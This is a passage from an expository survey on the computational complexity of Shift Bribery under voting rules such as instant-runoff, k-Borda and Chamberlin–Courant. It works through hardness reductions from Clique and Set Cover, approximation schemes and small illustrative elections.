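The proof reduces from Clique. Each person becomes a rival candidate, and each link becomes a voter who ranks the two linked people first and second and p third. These voters charge 1 to move p up any distance. The other voters make p trail the leader by k points and lose to every person by 2k − 3 votes, so to beat any one person, p must pass that person on k − 1 ballots.

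For a clique of four, p starts five votes behind each person and needs three passes to beat any one of them, so beating four people takes 12 passes. The budget is 6 and each payment moves p past two people, so all 12 passes must go toward beating those four. The six links must then all connect the same four people, so these four know one another. The campaign uses k(k − 1) unit shifts, a number that depends only on k, as a W[1]-hardness proof requires. In the proof based on Densest k-Subgraph, a single payment could move p past hundreds of rivals.

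The problem remains hard even if the campaign may use more shifts than the minimum. If every group of k people has few links, most payments in any campaign move p past only one of the k chosen rivals instead of two, so the campaign needs nearly twice as many payments. Faliszewski and colleagues use this to show that, under Gap-ETH, no fixed-parameter algorithm for the number of unit shifts can guarantee a ratio below 2. They did not know of any such algorithm that guarantees a constant ratio. When the parameter is the number of voters bribed, finding a campaign within any constant factor of the minimum is W[1]-hard.

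### When more support makes p lose

Elimination rules add another difficulty, because moving p up can hurt p. Instant-runoff voting, where the candidate with the fewest first choices leaves in each round, is also called the Hare rule and is the single-winner form of the single transferable vote (STV). Suppose 17 voters rank three candidates:

- Five voters: p, b, c
- Six voters: c, p, b
- Four voters: b, c, p
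- Two voters: b, p, c

| Campaign | First choices for p, b and c | Eliminated first | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 6, 6 | p | b beats c, 11 to 6 |
| Move p above c in one c, p, b vote | 6, 6, 5 | c | p beats b, 11 to 6 |
| Also move p above b in both b, p, c votes | 8, 4, 5 | b | c beats p, 9 to 8 |

A single unit shift makes p win, because it eliminates c, whose supporters prefer p to b. Two more shifts give p more first choices but eliminate b instead, and c wins because b's four remaining supporters prefer c to p. The two extra shifts alone also fail. They leave p with seven first choices, c with six and b with four, and c beats p by ten to seven after b is eliminated.

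The approximation methods for Borda and Maximin rely on extra shifts doing no harm. The two-stage method for Borda, for example, often buys more shifts than p needs. Under instant-runoff voting, extra shifts can turn a win for p into a loss. The campaigner has to influence the order in which rivals are eliminated as well as p's own support.

Three other elimination rules recount after each round but differ in whom they remove. The Coombs rule eliminates the candidate with the most last places, the Baldwin rule eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score, and the Nanson rule eliminates everyone whose Borda score is below average. Faliszewski and colleagues report that Shift Bribery is NP-hard for various elimination rules and credit the result to a 2018 paper by Maushagen, Neveling, Rothe and Selker.

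### Changing whole votes under the single transferable vote

There is a much stronger hardness result for STV when bribery replaces whole votes. *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting* (Hillebrand, Manurangsi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to announce a winner without revealing individual votes. It uses the margin of victory, which is the number of ballots that must be changed to change the winner. For STV, it proves that even approximating this margin within a factor of n^(1 − ζ) is NP-hard for every constant ζ > 0, where n is the number of voters.

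This is almost as bad as possible, since always answering "n voters" is never off by more than a factor of n. With 10,000 voters and ζ = 0.1, the formula gives a factor of about 4,000. In 1991, Bartholdi and Orlin had ruled out only a factor of 2.

Other rules allow much better estimates. For Borda and Plurality, polynomial-time algorithms compute the margin exactly. Computing it exactly is NP-hard for Maximin, but the gap between the two highest scores gives a good estimate. One changed ballot can narrow this gap by at most two votes. If the winner gets 500 votes in their worst pairwise contest and the runner-up gets 400 in theirs, the margin is therefore at least 50 ballots, and at most 101 by Hillebrand and colleagues' bound.

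For STV, they also bound the margin for any chosen elimination order that ends with a different winner. The margin is at most m² plus the sum, over all rounds, of how many votes the candidate due to leave has above the lowest score. This sum is easy to calculate for one order, but with ten candidates there are 3,265,920 such orders.

The result does not show that Shift Bribery under STV is equally hard to approximate, because the margin of victory counts how many whole ballots must change for any other candidate to win.

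## Borda scoring with a committee: choosing which rivals to overtake

Under k-Borda, p gets a seat if at most k − 1 rivals finish with more points.

Finding the cheapest campaign is NP-hard for Borda, and therefore also for k-Borda, since Borda is k-Borda with one seat. When the parameter is the number of unit shifts, the problem is fixed-parameter tractable for Borda, whatever the prices. For k-Borda, Bredereck and colleagues proved in their study of committees that it is W[1]-hard, even when every unit shift costs 1.

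With one winner, the starting scores tell the campaigner which rivals a campaign of s unit shifts has to bring down, and by how much. With k seats, up to k − 1 of these rivals may stay ahead, and the scores do not show which ones to leave alone. Suppose four voters elect a committee of two:

- Voter 1: b, c, a, p, d
- Voter 2: b, d, a, p, c
- Voter 3: a, p, b, c, d
- Voter 4: a, p, c, b, d

The Borda scores are 12 for a, 11 for b, 8 for p, 6 for c and 3 for d. With unit prices, it seems sensible to catch b rather than a, since b is only three points ahead of p. This takes three shifts. In every ranking, b is either three places above p or already below p, so two shifts would raise p to 10 points but leave b at 11.

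Candidate p needs only two shifts to catch a, although a is four points ahead. Since a stands directly above p in all four rankings, moving p past a in any two of them leaves both on ten points. Only b is then ahead, so p and a tie for the second seat.

In a larger election, the problem is hard because the campaigner has to find a group of rivals whom the preferred candidate can overtake with the same few purchases.

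### From a group of friends to a committee seat

The hardness proof starts from the Clique problem. An example is a network of five people, a to e, with links a–b, a–c, b–c, c–d and d–e. For a clique of size h = 3, the problem is to decide whether the network contains a triangle, and a, b and c form one.

The idea is easiest to see when voters charge a flat fee. Each person becomes a rival of p. Each link becomes a voter who ranks the two linked people first and second and p third, and who charges 1 to move p any distance. All other voters charge too much to bribe. Their votes are chosen so that the five rivals start with the same score, L, and p starts eight points behind. The committee has three seats, so p can win one with two rivals still ahead. The budget is 3.

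Three payments give p at most six points, so p reaches at most L − 2. For p to catch three rivals, each of them must lose at least two points, or at least six in total. The payments take at most six points from the five rivals, so all six must come from those three. The three links must therefore all connect the same three people.

| Votes bought | Points lost by a, b, c, d and e | Rivals above p | Seat for p? |
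|---|---|---|---|
| a–b, a–c, b–c | 2, 2, 2, 0, 0 | d, e | Yes |
| a–b, b–c, c–d | 1, 2, 2, 1, 0 | a, d, e | No |
| a–c, c–d, d–e | 1, 0, 2, 2, 1 | a, b, e | No |
| a–c, b–c, c–d | 1, 1, 3, 1, 0 | a, b, d, e | No |

The last row takes three points from c, one more than p needs, so it wastes a purchase. Of the ten ways to buy three of the five votes, only the triangle gives p a seat.

With unit prices, this simple version fails because p can pass only one of the two linked people in a vote. Suppose six people form a ring, a–b–c–d–e–f and back to a, and every link's voter ranks a, c or e directly above p. With a budget of six unit shifts, the campaigner can move p up one place in all six votes, which gives p six points and takes two each from a, c and e. The committee now has four seats, so p gets in even if b, d and f stay ahead, although the ring contains no triangle.

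Bredereck and colleagues prevent this by placing h³ filler candidates between p and the two linked people in each link's vote. For h = 3 there are 27 fillers, so passing one linked person takes 28 shifts and passing both takes 29. The budget is 3 × 29 = 87. Reaching a linked person in four votes would take at least 112 shifts, so p can do it in at most three. To win, p must then pass both people in each of the three votes, as with flat fees.

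The rest of the election sets the starting scores:

- Each link's voter has a counterpart with the reverse ranking, so that the two together give the same number of points to p, the five rivals and the fillers. In the counterpart's ranking, at least 87 fillers stand between p and any rival above p, so p cannot pass a rival there within the budget.
- Two more voters put p 89 points behind each of the five rivals. One ranks the rivals first, then 89 weak candidates, then p. The other ranks the weak candidates first, then p, then the rivals.
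- All the other voters rank the weak candidates last, so these candidates never compete for a seat.

The five-person network produces an election with 12 voters and 317 candidates. The successful campaign moves p up 29 places in the votes for a–b, a–c and b–c. This gives p 87 more points, for a total of L − 2. Candidates a, b and c each lose two points and tie with p for the third seat, behind d and e.

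For a network of N people and a clique of size h, the committee has N − h + 1 seats and the budget is

B = h(h − 1)/2 × (h³ + 2)

unit shifts. That is 396 for a clique of four and 1,270 for a clique of five, however many people the network contains. An algorithm that was fixed-parameter tractable in the number of unit shifts would therefore make Clique fixed-parameter tractable too.

### The hard cases need large committees

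Shift Bribery under k-Borda still has a polynomial-time algorithm for any fixed number of shifts. Bredereck and colleagues observe that an algorithm can try every way of assigning s unit shifts to n voters, of which there are at most nˢ. With a thousand voters, this bound is a billion for three shifts and 10¹⁵ for five.

The reduction needs a committee with room for nearly all the strong rivals. Looking for ten mutual friends among a thousand people produces an election with 991 seats and a campaign of 45,090 shifts. For a board or a shortlist with a handful of seats, the campaigner's choice is much smaller. Bredereck and colleagues treat the number of unit shifts as a parameter on its own. If the number of seats is also small, the single-winner algorithm can be extended as follows:

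1. For a given number of shifts s, list the rivals who started more than s points ahead of p.
2. If the list has more than s + k − 1 names, no campaign of s shifts can succeed. At least s + 1 rivals would each have to lose a point, and s shifts take only s points.
3. Otherwise, try every choice of k − 1 listed rivals to leave alone. For each choice, use the single-winner method to find the cheapest s shifts that bring the others down far enough.

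With three seats and five shifts, the list has at most seven names, so there are at most 21 ways to choose the two rivals to leave alone. With ten seats and five shifts, there are at most 2,002. In general, k seats and s shifts give at most 2^(s + k − 1) choices. The single-winner problem is fixed-parameter tractable in s, so the committee problem is fixed-parameter tractable in s + k.

As with one winner, the computer needs to try only a limited range of values for s. Let g be the gap in points between p and the k-th strongest rival. The cheapest campaign never needs more than g shifts, because any g shifts bring p at least level with that rival and leave at most k − 1 rivals ahead. It needs at least g/2 shifts, because p must catch at least one of the k strongest rivals, each of whom starts at least g points ahead, and each shift closes a gap by at most two points.

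The W[1]-hardness result therefore matters mainly for elections with many seats and many strong rivals. If a thousand rivals start with equal scores and the preferred candidate must overtake three of them, there are 166,167,000 possible groups to choose from. If the candidate must overtake ten, there are about 2.6 × 10²³.

### The hard cases are easy to solve nearly

In the election built from the five-person network, p starts 89 points behind the five rivals. Any 89 unit shifts bring p up to their starting score, so the campaigner can win p a seat without looking at the network. This takes two more shifts than the 87 that the triangle makes possible.

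Even if the network has no triangle, 88 shifts are enough. They leave p one point below the rivals' starting score, so three rivals must lose one point each. Two links always involve at least three people, so it is enough to move p to the top of two links' votes, which takes only 58 shifts. The campaigner can use the other 30 anywhere. The hard question in this election is therefore whether p needs 87 or 88 shifts to win a seat.

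For a clique of any size h, B + h − 1 arbitrary shifts are enough. When h is 10, that is 45,099 shifts instead of 45,090. These elections pose no difficulty for a campaigner who can accept a slightly more expensive plan, but others might, so a guarantee has to cover every election.

Elkind and colleagues' factor-2 algorithm for Borda provides such a guarantee. They stated it for one winner, but their argument also works for a committee. Suppose the cheapest campaign for a seat makes K unit shifts. After it, at most k − 1 rivals have more points than p. As with one winner, each of the other rivals started at most 2K points ahead of p, so any 2K unit shifts bring p at least level with all of them and win a seat.

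The rest of the proof compares only the prices of shifts, so it doesn't depend on the number of seats. The two-stage algorithm doesn't need to identify which rivals the best campaign overtakes, because it only recounts the votes after each plan.

In the four-voter election, the cheapest campaign makes two shifts. The algorithm might use its first two shifts on voter 1, moving p past a and c. Then a and b both have eleven points and p has ten, so p has no seat. A third shift anywhere brings p to eleven points and a tie, so the campaign costs 3 instead of 2.

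The version by Elkind and Faliszewski extends to committees in the same way. If the cheapest successful campaign raises p's score by q points, the rivals it overtakes started at most 2q points ahead, so any campaign that raises p's score by 2q points wins p a seat. The approximation factor of 2 therefore holds for every rule that elects the k highest scorers under some scoring rule, including SNTV and Bloc with weighted voters, for which the exact problem is NP-hard.

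### Coming within any chosen margin at unit prices

With unit prices, k-Borda also has a PTAS. It extends the method that Faliszewski and colleagues designed for a single winner, which individually treats only the rivals who started very far ahead. With several seats, the campaigner also has to choose which of these rivals to overtake.

For a margin of ε, the algorithm tries each possible number of shifts K, starting with the smallest:

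1. List the rivals who started more than (1 + ε)K points ahead of p.
2. If the list has at most k − 1 names, make any (1 + ε)K shifts. Candidate p then gets a seat.
3. Otherwise, try every group of listed rivals that is just large enough to leave k − 1 of them ahead. For each group, find the fewest unit shifts that bring all its members down to the score p will have after K shifts.
4. If K shifts are enough for some group, make them and add arbitrary shifts until the total is (1 + ε)K.

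If a campaign of K shifts can succeed, the group has fewer than 1/ε members. At least as many listed rivals as the group has members finish no higher than p, so each of them loses more than εK points, and K shifts take only K points from all rivals combined. With a margin of 10%, the algorithm therefore never has to choose more than nine rivals.

Suppose there are 20 seats, K is 1,000 and the margin is 10%. If 25 rivals start more than 1,100 points ahead of the preferred candidate, 19 of them can stay ahead and the candidate must overtake the other six. There are 177,100 ways to choose those six. If 30 rivals started that far ahead, eleven would have to lose more than 100 points each, which is impossible with 1,000 shifts. The algorithm would then move on to a larger K.

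For each group, the algorithm can use the single-winner table of lost points. But with six rivals who must each lose well over 100 points, the table has trillions of entries. Linear programming is faster when K is large. With six chosen rivals, a corner solution has at most six voters with fractional shifts, and the 100 extra shifts easily make up for rounding those shifts down.

The number of groups remains a problem, since there are about 1.9 × 10¹² ways to choose nine rivals out of a hundred. For any fixed margin, the number of groups is polynomial in the number of candidates, but the degree grows as the margin shrinks.

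### Why the search over groups cannot be avoided

Faliszewski and colleagues gave an EPTAS for a single winner with unit prices. For k-Borda, the hardness proof rules out an EPTAS unless Clique is fixed-parameter tractable.

If an EPTAS for k-Borda existed, we could use it to tell whether a network contains the clique, by running it with ε = 1/(2B) on the election built from the network. If the network contains the clique, the cheapest successful campaign costs B, so the EPTAS would find one that costs at most B + 1/2, which means at most B because costs are whole numbers. If there is no clique, every successful campaign costs at least B + 1. In the triangle example, B is 87 and ε is 1/174.

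The running time would be some function of 2B times a polynomial of fixed degree. Since B depends only on h, this would be a fixed-parameter algorithm for Clique. The PTAS avoids this contradiction because, at such a small margin, its running time contains the network's size raised to a power that grows with B.

Faliszewski and colleagues used the same reasoning for single-winner Borda with all-or-nothing prices, where a small budget can pay for very long shifts. In a committee election, having to choose which rivals to overtake is enough to rule out an EPTAS, even at unit prices.

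### When shifts have different prices

With arbitrary prices, the size of the committee matters even more. The strongest guarantees that follow from the published methods are:

| Prices | One seat | A fixed number of seats | Any number of seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | EPTAS | EPTAS | PTAS |
| Arbitrary | PTAS | PTAS | At most twice the minimum |

For a fixed number of seats k, the campaigner can try every set of k − 1 rivals to ignore and run the single-winner scheme against the rest. The single-winner proofs still work, because removing conditions on some rivals never makes the linear programs harder to satisfy or increases the number of rivals who need care. With 100 candidates, there are 4,851 sets to try for three seats and about 1.7 × 10¹² for ten, so this approach is useful only for small committees.

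The unit-price scheme for large committees relies on cheap extra shifts to catch the rivals only slightly ahead of p. With arbitrary prices, these shifts may not be cheap. The campaigner may then have to choose hundreds of rivals to overtake, each a few points ahead, from an even longer list.

Letting a linear program choose which rivals to overtake does not work, because it can choose fractions of rivals. Suppose p must overtake six of twelve rivals, each of whom is ten points too high. The program may take five points from each of the twelve and count this as overtaking six, even though all twelve would still be ahead of p. In the single-winner scheme, the program does not have to choose, because its conditions cover every rival.

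No published result appears to settle whether a PTAS exists for k-Borda with arbitrary prices and any number of seats. Faliszewski and colleagues suggested in 2019 that their technique might extend to campaigns whose actions affect several voters at once and to elections with approval ballots, but did not mention k-Borda. In 2025, Hota and colleagues still cited the study by Bredereck and colleagues for the complexity of k-Borda. The best known guarantee for large committees therefore remains a factor of 2, and it is unknown whether a polynomial-time algorithm can do better.

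## Chamberlin–Courant committees, where moving one candidate changes who else is elected

k-Borda awards seats based only on each candidate's own points, so the committee can consist of people who appeal to the same voters. In the club election, k-Borda elects a and b to the two seats, and voter 5, who ranks c first and p second, gets only their third choice. The Chamberlin–Courant rules score whole committees. Each voter's representative is the committee member they rank highest. A committee's score is the sum of the points voters give their representatives, and the committee with the highest score wins.

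The Borda version uses Borda points. The approval version uses t-Approval points, so a committee's score is the number of voters who have at least one of their top t candidates on it. For the club, four of the six possible committees score as follows:

| Committee | Voter 1 (a, b, p, c) | Voter 2 (a, b, c, p) | Voter 3 (a, p, b, c) | Voter 4 (c, b, p, a) | Voter 5 (c, p, b, a) | Borda version | Approval version, t = 2 |
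|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| a, c | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 15 | 5 |
| a, p | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| b, p | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 5 |

The Borda version elects a and c, because every voter ranks one of them first. To get p a seat, the manager needs an hour with voter 4 and an hour with voter 5, after which {a, p} and {a, c} tie on 14 points. In the approval version, {a, c} and {b, p} both satisfy all five voters, so p already belongs to a winning committee.

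Chamberlin and Courant proposed the rule in *Representative Deliberations and Representative Decisions* (1983) as a form of proportional representation concerned with representative deliberations as well as decisions. Because one member may represent any number of voters, the rule suits a committee that mainly deliberates, or one whose members cast weighted votes (*Preferences Single-Peaked on a Tree*, 2020). In the club, a's vote would have a weight of three and c's a weight of two.

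The rule also suits choices where variety matters. *Properties of Multiwinner Voting Rules* (Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an airline choosing a few films for long flights. If two films appeal to the same passengers, the airline needs only one of them. A university shortlisting job applicants would normally invite both of two similar candidates, so a rule like k-Borda suits it better.

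### One shift can replace the whole committee

Because the rule judges members together, helping one candidate can change which colleagues fit best. Suppose three voters elect two of four candidates by the Borda version:

- Voter 1: c, p, a, b
- Voter 2: a, c, b, p
- Voter 3: b, p, a, c

The committee {b, c} wins with eight points, and every other committee has at most seven. If p moves above c in voter 1's ranking, {a, p} wins with eight points, and every other committee has at most seven. Candidate a gains a seat and b loses one, although no voter has changed the order of a and b.

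This example is the smallest case of a construction in *Robustness Among Multiwinner Voting Rules* (Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2017). Under Chamberlin–Courant, for any number of seats, swapping two adjacent candidates in one ranking can replace the entire committee. Under SNTV, Bloc and k-Borda, such a swap never needs to replace more than one member.

They also connect this instability with the difficulty of computing the winners. If a swap never replaced more than one member under some rule, and committee scores were easy to calculate, the winners would be easy to compute too. A computer could start with an imaginary election in which every voter ranks the same k candidates on top, so that these k win, and turn it into the real election in at most n × m² swaps. After each swap, it would compare the current committee with every committee that differs from it in one member, and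 keep the best. With 100 candidates and ten seats, that means 900 comparisons per swap.

This method would find a winning committee in polynomial time, even if one swap could replace two members, or any other fixed number. Finding a winning Chamberlin–Courant committee is NP-hard, although the score of any one committee is easy to calculate. So unless P = NP, the number of members that one swap can replace must grow with committee size.

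### Checking whether p already has a seat

Before spending anything, a campaign manager would want to know whether p needs a campaign. Under k-Borda, the manager can find out by adding up the candidates' points. Under the Chamberlin–Courant rules, the manager has to compare committees, and 100 candidates can form about 1.7 × 10¹³ committees of ten.

A reduction from the problem of placing cameras at k junctions shows that no fast method exists in general unless P = NP. Each junction becomes a candidate. For each street, two voters each approve the junctions at both ends. One more voter approves p and a filler candidate, and the committee has k + 1 seats.

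If k cameras can watch every street, those k junctions and p together satisfy every voter, so p is on a winning committee. If k cameras are not enough, any committee of k + 1 that includes p leaves some street unwatched. Replacing p with a junction on that street loses at most one voter and gains at least two, so no committee with p can win. In a town with three junctions and a street between each pair, p can win a seat on a committee of three but not on a committee of two, because watching every street takes two cameras.

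*On the complexity of achieving proportional representation* (2008) shows that a winning committee can be found in polynomial time when the number of seats is fixed, because a computer can try every committee. With three seats and 100 candidates, there are 161,700 possible committees. The degree of the polynomial grows with the number of seats, and *Parameterized Intractability for Multi-Winner Election under the Chamberlin-Courant Rule* (2022) reports that the problem is not fixed-parameter tractable in that number under the usual assumptions. It is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of voters or in the number of candidates.

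A yes answer is hard even to check, because the manager would have to produce a committee that includes p and show that no other committee scores higher. Bredereck and colleagues proved in the 2017 paper that the Borda version is NP-hard and coNP-hard, where coNP is the class of problems whose no answers have proofs that a computer can check quickly. If a coNP-hard problem belonged to NP, NP and coNP would be equal, which researchers consider unlikely.

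Sonar, Dey and Misra (2020) proved in *On the complexity of Winner Verification and Candidate Winner* that both versions are complete for Θ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time if it may submit one batch of NP questions to a perfect solver. Here the questions are whether some committee reaches a given score and whether some committee with p reaches it, for every possible score. In the club's Borda election, where no committee can score more than 15, thirty questions are enough.

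Even checking whether one particular committee wins is coNP-complete. Sonar and colleagues start from the problem of deciding, given a list of triples of people, whether some k people include a member of every triple. For each triple, they create k voters who all rank its three members in the top three places. Each of these k voters ranks a different one of k stand-in candidates fourth, followed by many fillers whom no other voter ranks near the top.

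A committee of the k stand-ins gives every voter their fourth choice. If some k people include a member of every triple, a committee of those people gives every voter a top-three choice and beats the stand-ins. If no such group exists, every other committee leaves at least one voter with a representative ranked below all their fillers. There are enough fillers that this one voter's loss outweighs the gains of all the others. The stand-ins therefore win exactly when no such group exists.

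For Chamberlin–Courant committees, Shift Bribery is NP-hard even with unit prices and a budget of zero, where the task is only to decide whether p already has a seat. Limiting the number of unit shifts therefore can't make the problem easier. As with Swap Bribery, the zero-budget case also rules out every approximation ratio.

### Electing one member at a time

A club can avoid this difficulty and still get a varied committee by choosing members one at a time. The greedy version of a Chamberlin–Courant rule starts with an empty committee and repeatedly adds the candidate who raises the committee's score the most, using a fixed order to break ties. In the approval version, this is the candidate with the most approvals from voters who don't approve of any current member. With 1,000 voters, 100 candidates and ten seats, counting these approvals takes about a million steps.

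The greedy committee always has at least 63% of the best possible score. Suppose the best committee of k scores 1,000 and the greedy committee has reached 400. Adding all k members of the best committee would close the gap of 600. Their separate gains add up to at least their joint gain, so one of them alone would close at least 1/k of the gap. The greedy rule adds the candidate with the largest gain, so each step leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the gap. After k steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best score, which is always less than 37%.

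Bredereck and colleagues, in their 2016 study of committees, treat the greedy procedures as voting rules in their own right, since a society might use them in place of the exact ones. One of these is a greedy approval rule in which each voter approves t candidates. With m candidates and k seats, t is m × w/k, rounded up, where w satisfies w × eʷ = k. With 100 candidates and ten seats, each voter approves 18 candidates. This rule is the main part of an approximation scheme for the exact Borda version.

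A greedy committee can be worse than the best one. Elkind and colleagues give an election with two seats and two voters, one ranking b, c, d, a and the other a, c, d, b. The exact Borda version elects a and b, so both voters get their favourite. The greedy version first elects c, who has four Borda points against three each for a and b. That leaves one seat, so only one voter gets their favourite.

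*Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) calls the greedy approval rule seq-CC and notes as an advantage that all existing members stay if the committee grows by a seat. But since each choice depends on the members already elected, a small change in an early round can affect every later one.

### A shift that costs p the seat

A committee rule is candidate-monotone if moving a member of a winning committee up in a vote always leaves that candidate on some winning committee, though the other members may change. The exact Chamberlin–Courant rules have this property. When p passes a rival in one vote, committees that include p cannot lose points, because their highest-ranked member in that vote is at least as high as before, and committees without p cannot gain any. So if p was on a winning committee, some committee with p still wins.

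The greedy rules do not have this property. Suppose eleven voters elect two candidates by the greedy approval version with t = 2, and ties favour b over a. Each x stands for a different filler candidate:

- Three voters approve a and b.
- Three voters approve b and p.
- One voter approves p and x.
- Four voters approve x and a, and rank p third.

Candidate a has seven approvals, b has six and p has four, so a wins the first seat. Four voters still have no approved member. All four approve p and three approve b, so p wins the second seat.

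Suppose the campaign persuades voters in the last group to move p up one place, so that p replaces a among their approved candidates.

| Unit shifts | Approvals for a, b and p | First seat | Support for the second seat | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7, 6, 4 | a | p 4, b 3 | a, p |
| 1 | 6, 6, 5 | b, on the tie-break | a 3, p 2 | a, b |
| 2 | 5, 6, 6 | b or p | p 3, a 2 if b was first; a 5, b 3 if p was first | b, p or a, p |

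After one shift, b takes the first seat, and three of p's supporters no longer count toward the second. That seat goes to a, so p loses the place it would have had with no campaign. A second shift wins it back, whichever way the tie between b and p is broken. Under the exact approval rule, p would keep its seat throughout, because {a, p} satisfies all eleven voters in each case.

Elkind and colleagues proved in the 2015 paper that the greedy Borda version has the same defect, using an example with six voters and two seats. Candidate c moves above a in one ranking, which breaks a tie for the first seat in favour of b. The second seat then goes to a, and c, who could have won it before the move, is not elected.

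As under instant-runoff voting, a campaign therefore can't rely on a few extra shifts as a safety margin, and its plan can fail if a voter ranks p higher than expected.

### A chain that leads to the last seat

Bredereck and colleagues use the fact that moving one candidate can change who else is elected to prove that planning a campaign is computationally hard under the greedy rules, even when the preferred candidate p needs only a few unit shifts. They reduce from Set Cover, which asks whether an employer can cover every required skill by hiring at most h applicants.

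Suppose the employer needs accounting, French and law, and can hire two people. Ann knows accounting and French, Ben knows French and law, and Cara knows law. The election has two candidates for each applicant and each skill, a "yes" twin and a "no" twin. There are seven seats, one for each pair of twins and one that either p or a rival, r, will win. Ties favour "no" twins over "yes" twins, and r over p.

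A simplified version of the construction has 436 voters:

- Large blocks of voters approve both twins of a pair. There are 90 for Ann's twins, 80 for Ben's, 70 for Cara's, 60 for accounting, 50 for French and 40 for law. Another 30 voters approve both p and r.
- For each applicant, one swing voter approves the no twin and ranks p just below the approved positions.
- For each skill that an applicant has, one voter approves the applicant's yes twin and the skill's no twin.
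- For each skill, one voter approves the yes twin and r.
- Five more voters each approve one of Ann's no twin, Ben's no twin, the yes twins for French and law, and r. They make the approvals of every pair of twins equal.

Filler candidates take up the voters' other approvals. A campaign can cheaply win over only the swing voters, each of whom costs one unit shift.

At the start, Ann's twins have 92 approvals each, Ben's 82, Cara's 71, accounting's 61, French's 52 and law's 42. Candidate r has 34 and p has 30. Ann's "no" twin wins the first seat on the tie-break. The 90 voters in Ann's block now approve a committee member, so Ann's "yes" twin drops from 92 to 2, too few to win a later seat. The "no" twin wins in each of the other five pairs in the same way. Candidate r then takes the last seat with 34 approvals to p's 30.

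If the campaign pays Ann's swing voter, the effects spread through the count:

1. Candidate p replaces Ann's no twin among that voter's approved candidates. The yes twin now leads by 92 to 91 and wins the first seat.
2. The two voters who approve Ann's yes twin and the no twin of accounting or French now have an approved member. Both no twins lose a supporter, so the yes twins for accounting and French win their seats.
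3. The two voters who approve one of these yes twins and r now also have an approved member, so r loses two supporters.

This one shift changes three of the seven members. p also gains a point that it keeps until the final round, because the swing voter approves no other candidate on the committee. But r still wins the last seat by 32 to 31, so the campaign needs a second swing voter.

| Swing voters paid | Skills whose yes twin wins | Final score of r | Final score of p | Last seat |
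|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 34 | 30 | r |
| Ann's and Ben's | All three | 31 | 32 | p |
| Ann's and Cara's | All three | 31 | 32 | p |
| Ben's and Cara's | French and law | 32 | 32 | r, on the tie-break |

Candidate p gets in exactly when the two applicants together have all three skills. In general, r starts ahead of p by h − 1 points plus one for each skill. Paying h swing voters gives p h points, and r loses one point for each covered skill, so p wins only if the h applicants together have every skill. Because the campaign uses h unit shifts, a fixed-parameter algorithm for the number of shifts would solve Set Cover in fixed-parameter time. The problem is therefore W[2]-hard for this parameter, even with unit prices. The proof covers the greedy approval rules with t ≥ 3.

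### Why a larger budget does not help

A manager who could afford a third shift in this example wouldn't need to know anyone's skills, because paying all three swing voters gives p 33 points against 31 for r. To rule out approximation as well, Bredereck and colleagues add two candidates, an open gate and a shut gate, who compete for an extra seat filled just before the last one. Candidate p has the same chance as before if the open gate wins that seat, and no chance if the shut gate does.

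The gate counts the paid swing voters. Each swing voter approves both the shut gate and an applicant's no twin. If the campaign hasn't paid the voter, the no twin has already won a seat by the time the count reaches the gate, so the voter no longer counts. If the campaign has paid, the voter still has no approved member and supports the shut gate. The open gate has h supporters and wins ties, so it wins as long as the campaign has paid at most h voters.

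A large block of voters approves both the open gate and r. If the open gate wins, these voters already have a committee member they approve, so r is left with its usual supporters. If the shut gate wins, r keeps the entire block, and p can't catch up however many swing voters the campaign has paid. In all other rankings, so many fillers separate p from the approved positions that a budget of α × h is too small to move p into them, for whatever constant α the proof considers.

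A campaign with ten times the minimum budget therefore still has to pay exactly h swing voters whose applicants cover every skill. An algorithm that guaranteed a cost within ten times the minimum, or within any other constant factor, would have to find such a group. No fixed-parameter algorithm parameterized by the number of shifts can give such a guarantee unless every W[2] problem is fixed-parameter tractable, and no polynomial-time algorithm can unless P = NP.

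The greedy Borda version needs one more device, because every position in a ranking is worth a different number of points. Bredereck and colleagues add a candidate, b, whom so many voters rank first that b always wins the first seat. After that, a candidate gains one point from a voter for each place the voter ranks them above b, and none if the voter ranks them below b. The proof can then give twins one or two points by placing them just above b, or thousands by putting a long row of fillers between them and b. A swing voter ranks an applicant's no twin first, p second and b third. Moving p up one place takes a point from the no twin and gives it to p, and the rest of the chain works as in the approval version.

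With one seat, the greedy Borda version is the ordinary Borda rule, so this hardness appears only with several seats. For several seats and weighted votes, Bredereck and colleagues also rule out constant-factor approximation when the number of voters is the parameter.

### Why k-Borda campaigns are more forgiving

Shift Bribery for k-Borda is hard to solve exactly, but it has a factor-2 approximation because a unit shift never raises a rival's score, so even a badly chosen shift helps p catch up.

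Under the greedy rules, a rival's support changes whenever somebody else wins a seat. In the election with the gate, bribing one swing voter too many takes nothing from r and lets r keep a block of supporters it would otherwise have lost. The loss from a mistake can be far greater than the one point that a unit shift is worth under k-Borda.

Under the exact Chamberlin–Courant rules, moving p up never makes p lose a seat, as under k-Borda, but it may change who else is elected. *Committee Scoring Rules* (2018) studies rules that score a committee by its members' positions in each ranking. It shows that only those that add up separate scores for the individual members, as k-Borda does, guarantee that a winning committee remains a winner when one of its members passes an outsider. A campaign for a whole committee rather than for p alone would therefore need more care under the Chamberlin–Courant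 rules.

### How far real elections resemble the hard ones

The elections in these proofs are unusual. In the example with 436 voters, 390 approve both twins of some pair, the twins in each pair start tied, and a single vote or a tie-break decides six of the seven seats. Real elections may include similar candidates, but probably not a whole list of exactly balanced pairs whose supporters overlap as the proofs require. The proofs don't show how common such elections are.

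There is some evidence that winners under the exact rules are easier to find in practice. Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko, in *Achieving Fully Proportional Representation is Easy in Practice*, tested several algorithms on real preference data and artificial elections, and even very simple, fast ones often found committees with nearly perfect scores. This helps a society that wants a good committee more than it helps a campaign manager, because two committees with the same score can have entirely different members. In the club's approval election, for example, {a, c} and {b, p} both satisfy everyone.

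The exact Borda version is also easy when preferences are single-peaked, meaning the candidates can be placed on a line, such as from left to right, so that every voter likes candidates less the further they are to either side of that voter's favourite. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) describes a dynamic program that takes about m² × n steps, or about ten million for 100 candidates and 1,000 voters. It moves along the line and stores the best score for each number of members and each possible rightmost member.

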